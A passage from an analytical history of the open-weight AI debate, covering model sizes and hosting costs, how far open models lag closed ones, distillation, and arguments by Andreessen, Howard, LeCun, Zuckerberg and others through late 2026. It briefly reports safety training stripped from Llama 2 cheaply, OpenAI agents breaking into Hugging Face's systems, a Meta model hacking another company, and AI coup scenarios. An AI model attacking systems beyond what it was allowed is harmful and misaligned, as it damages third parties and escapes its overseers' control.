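In 2015 OpenAI's researchers could run most of what they published on modest hardware, but the strongest open-weight models are now far too large for that. The Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen 3.8-Max in two sizes, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese report by @IT on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The smaller has 27 billion parameters and a permissive license, while the larger has 2.4 trillion parameters and a license that restricts commercial use.

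A common way to save memory is to store each parameter in half a byte. The small model then takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The large one takes up 1,200 gigabytes, which would fill 15 H100s of 80 gigabytes each and leave no memory for the computation itself. At $25,000 per chip, those 15 would cost $375,000.

Most people don't need to buy chips to use open models. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out that several companies run these models for customers over the internet. RedMonk put the cost of using Kimi K3, a Chinese model too large to run at home, at about half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Renting gives a small business or university a very capable AI at a reasonable price, and if one host raises its prices or refuses service, customers can move to another. But if a government ordered every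 host to cut a customer off, the published weights would be of little use to that customer without their own hardware.

Equal access to a model also doesn't let everyone run the same number of copies. A company with a million H100s could run more than 60,000 copies of the large Qwen model, while a person with $375,000 could barely run one. If power comes from having many AIs work together, as in the coup scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, publishing the weights does little to close the gap between the company and the person.

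### How far behind are open models?

By most estimates, open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compares models on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. Its *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

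The lag seems longer for hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for two open-weight models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, matched what closed models could do six or seven months earlier. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models already had. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

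These numbers may somewhat understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and a company may have a better model in its laboratory than the one it sells. But the lag is surprisingly short given how unequal the hardware is.

One reason is that matching an existing model takes far less computing power than being first to reach its level. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2, released five months later, scored almost the same on the index (146.5 to Grok's 147.4). Its training took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth as many. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and neither figure counts the experiments that came before the final training. But even if either figure were off by a factor of several, the difference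 would still be large.

Followers benefit from published research and from knowing what has already worked. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on it heavily, though several of them deny this. To the extent that they have, the open models indirectly benefited from the leaders' computing power. The leaders can try to prevent distillation, and Anthropic described stronger defenses against it in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that these defenses and the chip restrictions might increase Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months.

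### Does openness help the largest companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone won't make AI less concentrated, because a few companies will still control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. Those companies can also profit from openness. Meta and Google created PyTorch and TensorFlow, free tools that many researchers use to build AI, and can easily add what outsiders build with these tools to their own products.

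In more recent examples from RedMonk's analysis, Alibaba and Google use open models to attract cloud customers, and Nvidia uses its own to sell more hardware. A company that sells computing power has a good reason to want free software, since people who download a large model need computers to run it on.

This shows that openness can be profitable for the largest companies, but not that secrecy would leave them with less power. Users of a closed model depend on its developer as well as on whoever owns the data center. Opening the model removes their dependence on the developer and lets them choose among several data centers. Openness makes the largest companies stronger overall only if they gain more from other people's work than they lose from customers switching to free alternatives.

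Companies that sell closed models do seem to be losing some business to open ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, according to a figure @IT relays. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do. But a developer can't charge monopoly prices for long if a model nearly as good costs half as much.

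This protection depends on somebody continuing to pay for expensive models and give them away. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. China supports several open-weight developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, but it could end that support.

Open models that lag by a few months also limit a company's prices much more than they limit its power. Customers can often make do with a slightly older model, but defenders may not be able to. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If open models are a generation behind at a critical moment, the people who rely on them could similarly lack an ability that the newest model has.

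## How did the argument return after 2023?

In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. He expected this to become obvious to everyone within a few years. But other people had already started making the founders' argument, and they had something to distribute that OpenAI had lacked in 2015.

### Models that anyone could download

Meta released a language model called LLaMA in February 2023. GZERO Media reports that the company felt left behind by ChatGPT, and that Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, proposed releasing the model openly. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use it and that regulators might object. Mark Zuckerberg went ahead anyway, partly to attract talent and investors. At first Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone posted them online within about a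 week. In July Meta published Llama 2 under a license that let most businesses use it.

When OpenAI's founders talked about putting AI in everyone's hands, they had only papers and small programs to give away. A downloaded model is much closer to what Altman described to Levy, because it is a finished AI that its developer can't take back. Everyone who downloads a model has the same one, though a laboratory may have a better one and more computers.

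The founders also assumed that each AI would do what its user wanted, and open weights made this more true than they may have wanted. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. Someone who owns a copy doesn't have to accept the developer's restrictions, even if they intend harm.

### What the advocates of 2023 kept

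The investor Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z. He agreed that AI would help bad people do bad things, but argued that the same capabilities would help good people stop them. Altman had made a similar argument to Levy about ordinary people, but Andreessen relied on people whose job is prevention, such as those who work in cyberdefense or counterterrorism.

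Andreessen dropped most of the founders' other worries. He thought it was a "category error" to fear that AI might develop goals of its own, because he saw it as only mathematics and code that people control. His argument is less comforting after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, since a program can pursue something its owner didn't want without being alive.

Andreessen didn't much fear a monopoly either, unless the government protected it. He expected companies to sell AI to everyone because that is how they make the most money. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarizes his plan as letting large companies build AI as aggressively as they like and letting open-source AI spread without barriers. He was partly right about the market, which has made capable AI cheap or free for many people. But a company can sell one version to the public and keep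 a stronger one for itself or a few chosen customers, as OpenAI did with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, stayed closer to the 2015 argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023) that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Howard developed this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against proposals to license the development of powerful models.

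Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, any more than they can make a harmless pen. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore have to deny people direct access to them and allow only a narrow interface, such as a chat window. The developer's staff would still have the full model, and so would anyone who stole it. If AI became extremely powerful, these groups might dominate everyone else. Musk had made a similar point about theft in 2016, but he was worried about Google's lead, whereas Howard feared that safety laws would create the monopoly.

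This is a good reason to worry about licensing, but a government could require developers to give outside researchers, rival firms or public bodies more access than a chat window allows, without making the models free to download. Howard wanted the most powerful models to be available to everyone so society could work together against harm, according to a reader's notes on his *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Like the founders' argument, his depended on defenders being able to keep up.

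Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023 as governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, argues that more public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison." This is Raymond's argument about many eyes, applied to AI companies as well as their code. The statement doesn't claim that good AIs will defeat bad ones. More than 1,800 people signed it, including LeCun, the head of the French developer Mistral and an a16z partner. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should release models, so their signatures are weak evidence of support for releasing everything.

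LeCun went further on X that month, telling Max Tegmark and others who were warning about AI that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". He called this a catastrophe. He did not think language models would lead to human-level intelligence, so he had little reason to fear that releasing one would set off a hard takeoff.

LeCun also saw a different danger in an AI monopoly, which was control over information. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he wanted many kinds of assistant for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. The argument made by OpenAI's founders works only if good AIs are strong enough to stop bad ones. LeCun's version requires only that people can choose another assistant, so it can succeed even if attacking is far easier than defending, but it offers much less protection against someone with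 a weapon.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought more carefully about defense. The founders had assumed that defense would be possible. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), Buterin proposed making it possible by speeding up technologies that favor defenders, such as vaccines, systems that improve indoor air, and software that programmers can prove secure.

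Buterin doubted that many AIs could be relied on to balance one another. Ethereum's developers had tried to prevent any one version of its software from running most of the network. The leading version's share fell from above 70 percent to below 45 percent, but only because people worked at it. Buterin expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, because the strongest might quickly improve itself until nobody could restore the balance. Bostrom's objection was much the same, but Buterin shares the founders' dislike of concentrated power and has tried to keep a system decentralized.

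### What does one more release add?

In "Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" (September 2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the most thorough early case against publishing powerful models. They accepted that open source had usually been good for software and that open models helped research and competition. But they thought developers might soon build some models that would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, because nobody could recall them after release.

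Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of open release in other ways. They could release a model in stages, give vetted researchers deeper access, or pay outsiders to find problems. To share power or profits, a company could give the public a say in how it used its AI, or a share of the money. These methods would protect people only if the company kept its promises. OpenAI's own move from sharing AI to sharing its benefits had the same weakness.

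Advocates had two main replies. Mozilla's signatories pointed out that people misuse closed models too, and Howard thought restricting access would create a worse danger than the one it prevented. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues added a third in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), saying that critics often showed a model could help with something harmful without showing that it helped more than existing tools. They argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds.

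Suppose 100 people a year attempt some crime, and two succeed using search engines and existing software. If three would succeed with a new open model, the release causes one extra crime a year, not three. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to estimate this extra risk separately for each threat. In their approach, an assessor describes the threat, estimates the existing risk and defenses, and then looks for evidence of extra risk. The assessor then asks how easily society could defend against that extra risk, and states the assumptions.

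They found that the research so far was too limited to settle the matter for most threats. They did think open models had clearly worsened one problem, the creation of fake sexual images of real people. So the test doesn't always favor release, though many advocates use it as if it did.

The founders had compared a world in which everyone has AI with one in which only a villain or a monopolist does, whereas Kapoor and colleagues compared the world just before and just after a particular release. The second comparison is more practical, and researchers can sometimes make it by experiment, as Hong and colleagues tried to do in biology.

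But small risks can add up. If each of ten releases raises the number of successful crimes by 10%, the number grows from 2 to about 5.2 a year, although no single release looks alarming. Developers can also use the test as an excuse to publish whatever their rivals have already published. And the test works poorly for a new danger, because the best evidence may arrive only after the release.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* takes a middle position. Its author would like open models to trail the best ones by a year or two, giving people time to find the big risks and prepare for them. The author is less afraid of terrorists than of a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, and thinks human bodies would stay vulnerable even if defenders protected computers and power plants. The actual lag has been a few months, which leaves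 much less time to prepare.

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledged to a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI would bring enormous benefits. But he found it hard to imagine a stable world in which developers kept publishing ever more capable models, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He asked whether a model that could help discover new drugs should be open if it might also help someone make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon.

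### The large check the small

In July 2024, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, which performed nearly as well as the best closed models, and Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wanted AI to be widely deployed so that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's powerful AI systems catch people who use weaker ones. He thought that as long as everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions could use their greater computing power to stop bad actors who had less. Columbia Journalism Review quoted his line about larger actors in an article asking whether an open AI world was a good idea.

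This almost reverses the 2015 argument. Musk and Altman wanted many small actors to be able to resist a large one, whereas Zuckerberg wanted large actors to restrain small ones. He was counting on large actors having more computing power, the same inequality that makes Musk and Altman's argument hard to defend. If a hospital network and a criminal gang run the same model, but the hospital network has a thousand times as many computers, it can search for flaws far more thoroughly. But the same advantage would help a government or company that wanted to control its citizens or customers.

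Zuckerberg said that openness would stop a few companies from holding all the power. A business with its own copy of Llama does depend less on OpenAI, but if whoever has more computers wins, that business is still weak compared with Meta.

Large institutions could still check small villains if they were the only ones with the model. Zuckerberg's best reason for publishing it anyway was that secrecy would fail against a determined state. He pointed out that a model fits on a thumb drive and that China is good at espionage, so closing American models might deny them to small companies and universities but not to China. That is plausible, but theft takes effort and may not happen for some time, while publication gives the model to every adversary immediately.

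### Washington comes to favor open models

American officials at first treated open weights as a possible threat. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study them. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organized a letter urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of weights.

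In July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay, the NTIA reported that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, judge the marginal risk, and be ready to act if the danger grew. Europe's AI Act, also of 2024, took a similar middle course. It excuses open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose, in the law's terms, a "systemic risk".

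Competition with China soon mattered more than the NTIA's question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model nearly as good at reasoning as OpenAI's best public model. Within two weeks, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and open source wasn't its highest priority.

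The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. It called for leading open models "founded on American values". It left the decision to release a model to the developer, but promised to support open models, including by making it easier for startups and academics to get computing power.

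The founders' argument gave no reason to care which country an open model came from. Anyone can run an open model, so a Chinese one should help people resist a monopolist as well as an American one would. The Action Plan was concerned with American influence, but the more American models dominated, the less balanced power in the world would be.

A week later, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, saw this as a shift. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had never released everything and expected to keep training both open and closed models, according to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source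 Dream*. Meta began to hold back as it expected its models to become more powerful, much as OpenAI had when it moved from sharing AI to sharing its benefits.

OpenAI moved the other way within days. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that were its first open language models since GPT-2. To test how far the models could be misused, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI found that this version was less capable than its closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than existing open models, several of them Chinese. The release was therefore fairly safe by the marginal-risk test, but partly because others had published first. The earlier Chinese releases made it easier to justify releasing an American model.

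### The summer of Kimi K3

The dispute intensified again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model nearly matched the best American models at a much lower cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The U.S. administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

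Twenty-five companies and organizations, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. Most of it is about competition, but its passage on safety resembles the argument OpenAI's founders made. The signatories wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities". They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

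People who revived the argument after 2023 admitted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they mostly dropped the idea that AI might surpass human control, and never mentioned superintelligence. They also wanted defenders to have the same capabilities as attackers, without explaining why equal capabilities would be enough.

One good example came from earlier that month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards failed to distinguish defense from attack. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a Hugging Face manager quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight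 models*. This may be the closest case so far to Altman's picture of one AI stopping another. It shows that a defender can need an AI whose developer can't refuse to help. But GLM helped only after the break-in, and Hugging Face had expert staff. A developer could also arrange in advance for trusted defenders to use a closed model without those safeguards.

The advocates gained another case in June, when a United States order restricted access to two of Anthropic's closed models by nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic couldn't practically enforce this on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. People who relied on them lost access, which couldn't have happened to anyone running a downloaded model. The founders had feared that one company would have sole control of AI, but a government can also make use of that company's control.

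Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed OpenAI's openness with Altman in 2016. He wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or the Chinese army. He worried most that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and keep it for its soldiers and secret police, and he thought it hardly mattered whether that government also published some models.

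Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He feared that AI might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. Testing each model would settle more than arguing about openness in general. But a test can only estimate what people will later do with a published model. Amodei also admitted that the testing requirement would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

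The White House chose something close to the reverse. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that officials discussed guidelines with companies in early August. Under these guidelines, makers of the most capable closed American models would voluntarily submit them for testing before release, but American open models would be exempt. The exemption adds little risk while open models are less capable than closed ones. But if an American open model became the best at hacking, it would still be exempt, even though its release would be the hardest to undo.

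### Zuckerberg returns to balance

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. It distilled them from Muse Spark, its large closed model, and said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described this as the latest restart of a struggling strategy.

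Zuckerberg published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. It is the closest later statement to the 2015 argument. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and wrote that people and institutions with competing interests naturally check one another. He rejected the hope of building a single benevolent superintelligence using a version of Bostrom's political problem, arguing that no machine can be good to everyone because people want incompatible things.

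He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He made the same argument about computer security. The lawyer example is persuasive mainly because in court both sides get to speak, they follow the same rules, and a judge can enforce the result. But a hospital under cyberattack has no judge to turn to, and the attacker chooses when to begin.

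Zuckerberg also kept his 2024 argument. He wrote that police and armies have better weapons than citizens, and that society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than bad actors. With AI, he expected defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He proposed giving the government early versions of new models still in training. This might help against criminals, but it is hard to combine with a balance that favors individuals, because the further the government stays ahead of everyone who might misuse AI, the less citizens could do if the government itself misused it.

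The essay also proposes sharing superintelligence mainly through free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power, rather than through openness. People who use Meta's computers would depend on Meta, much as OpenAI's users depend on OpenAI. The timing was also awkward, because the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

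Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* replied with a comparison to the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules because it has nearly all the dragons. When the family splits, both sides keep their dragons and fight a civil war. This is only a story, but it illustrates a real weakness in Zuckerberg's argument, because two sides with comparable weapons may fight instead of restraining each other. The author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

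### Scott Alexander changes his mind, somewhat

Scott Alexander had compared OpenAI's plan to giving away nuclear bombs, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he said he was neutral about open weights. He expected them to prove unsustainable eventually, but he didn't want to spend effort on banning them now.

He explained that in 2015 he and other critics hadn't known how much AI would depend on computing power. They had pictured an algorithm that could leak, letting anyone who had it become a leading developer. Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. He thought the best closed models would stay about six months ahead, which would give people time to see a danger coming.

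This claim is a little too strong. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a company with some money can improve an open model for its own purposes. But that didn't make Anysphere a rival to OpenAI, which is what matters for Alexander's old fear.

His other reason was political. He thought governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one. He expected AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and he thought the first few deaths would lead to a ban. He conceded that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that there might be no small disaster before a large one. A ban would also stop only new releases, so his plan works best if the models already in circulation by then can't help someone commit mass murder.

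### Late 2026

American companies kept adopting Chinese models. A congressional report in November examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per unit of text. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) found the report vague about the security risks but praised its proposal that the United States support American open models.

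The administration was also considering making companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without banning it, and had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said it was still unclear what the party would do about AI.

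Officials have few good tools once a model has been released. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain.

### Who gains?

Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a Chinese analysis of the July letter, went through many of the interests:

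| Who | Main interest | Effect of successful open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | More people need chips to run models |
| Microsoft | Sells cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI | It depends less on a single supplier |
| Meta | Sells advertising | Rivals can charge less for their models |
| a16z and Y Combinator | Invest in startups | Startups avoid the cost of training large models |
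| OpenAI and Anthropic | Sell access to closed models | They lose customers or have to cut prices |

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations near $1 trillion.

OpenAI's behavior was the hardest to predict. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped it with Anthropic, and reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, thought greater scrutiny of open models risked regulatory capture. OpenAI was not among the letter's first signatories, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that it and Google joined over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

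Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* called signing the letter a selfish act that also served customers. That seems fair, but it doesn't address safety. A long list of companies that would profit from open models is poor evidence that the models are safe. Anthropic's warnings would also help Anthropic if they led to restrictions on its competitors, but Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his company from cheaper rivals, which makes him a little more credible.

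### Descent or reinvention?

A few people took part in both debates. Musk gave the July 2026 letter his "full support", although SpaceX didn't sign it. Brockman told reporters that month that AI was "very important to democratize". He favored more models and more use, but didn't repeat his 2016 argument that many agents with similar capabilities could keep a bad one in check. Alexander and Amodei were skeptics in both debates.

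Most of the other advocates probably didn't get the argument from OpenAI. Zuckerberg began his 2024 essay with Linux, and the July letter begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which published its browser's code in 1998 and credited Raymond's essay as an influence. Musk also said he had wanted a Linux version of AI, so he and the later advocates seem to have drawn separately on the same tradition. Buterin came to the argument through cryptocurrency, which the cypherpunks strongly influenced.

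Zuckerberg's 2026 essay is the most doubtful case. Its language of checks and balances closely resembles Isaacson's account of the Palo Alto dinner, published three years earlier. But Zuckerberg credited the idea to democratic government, and he had been building toward it since 2024. There seems to be no evidence that he took it from Musk or Altman.
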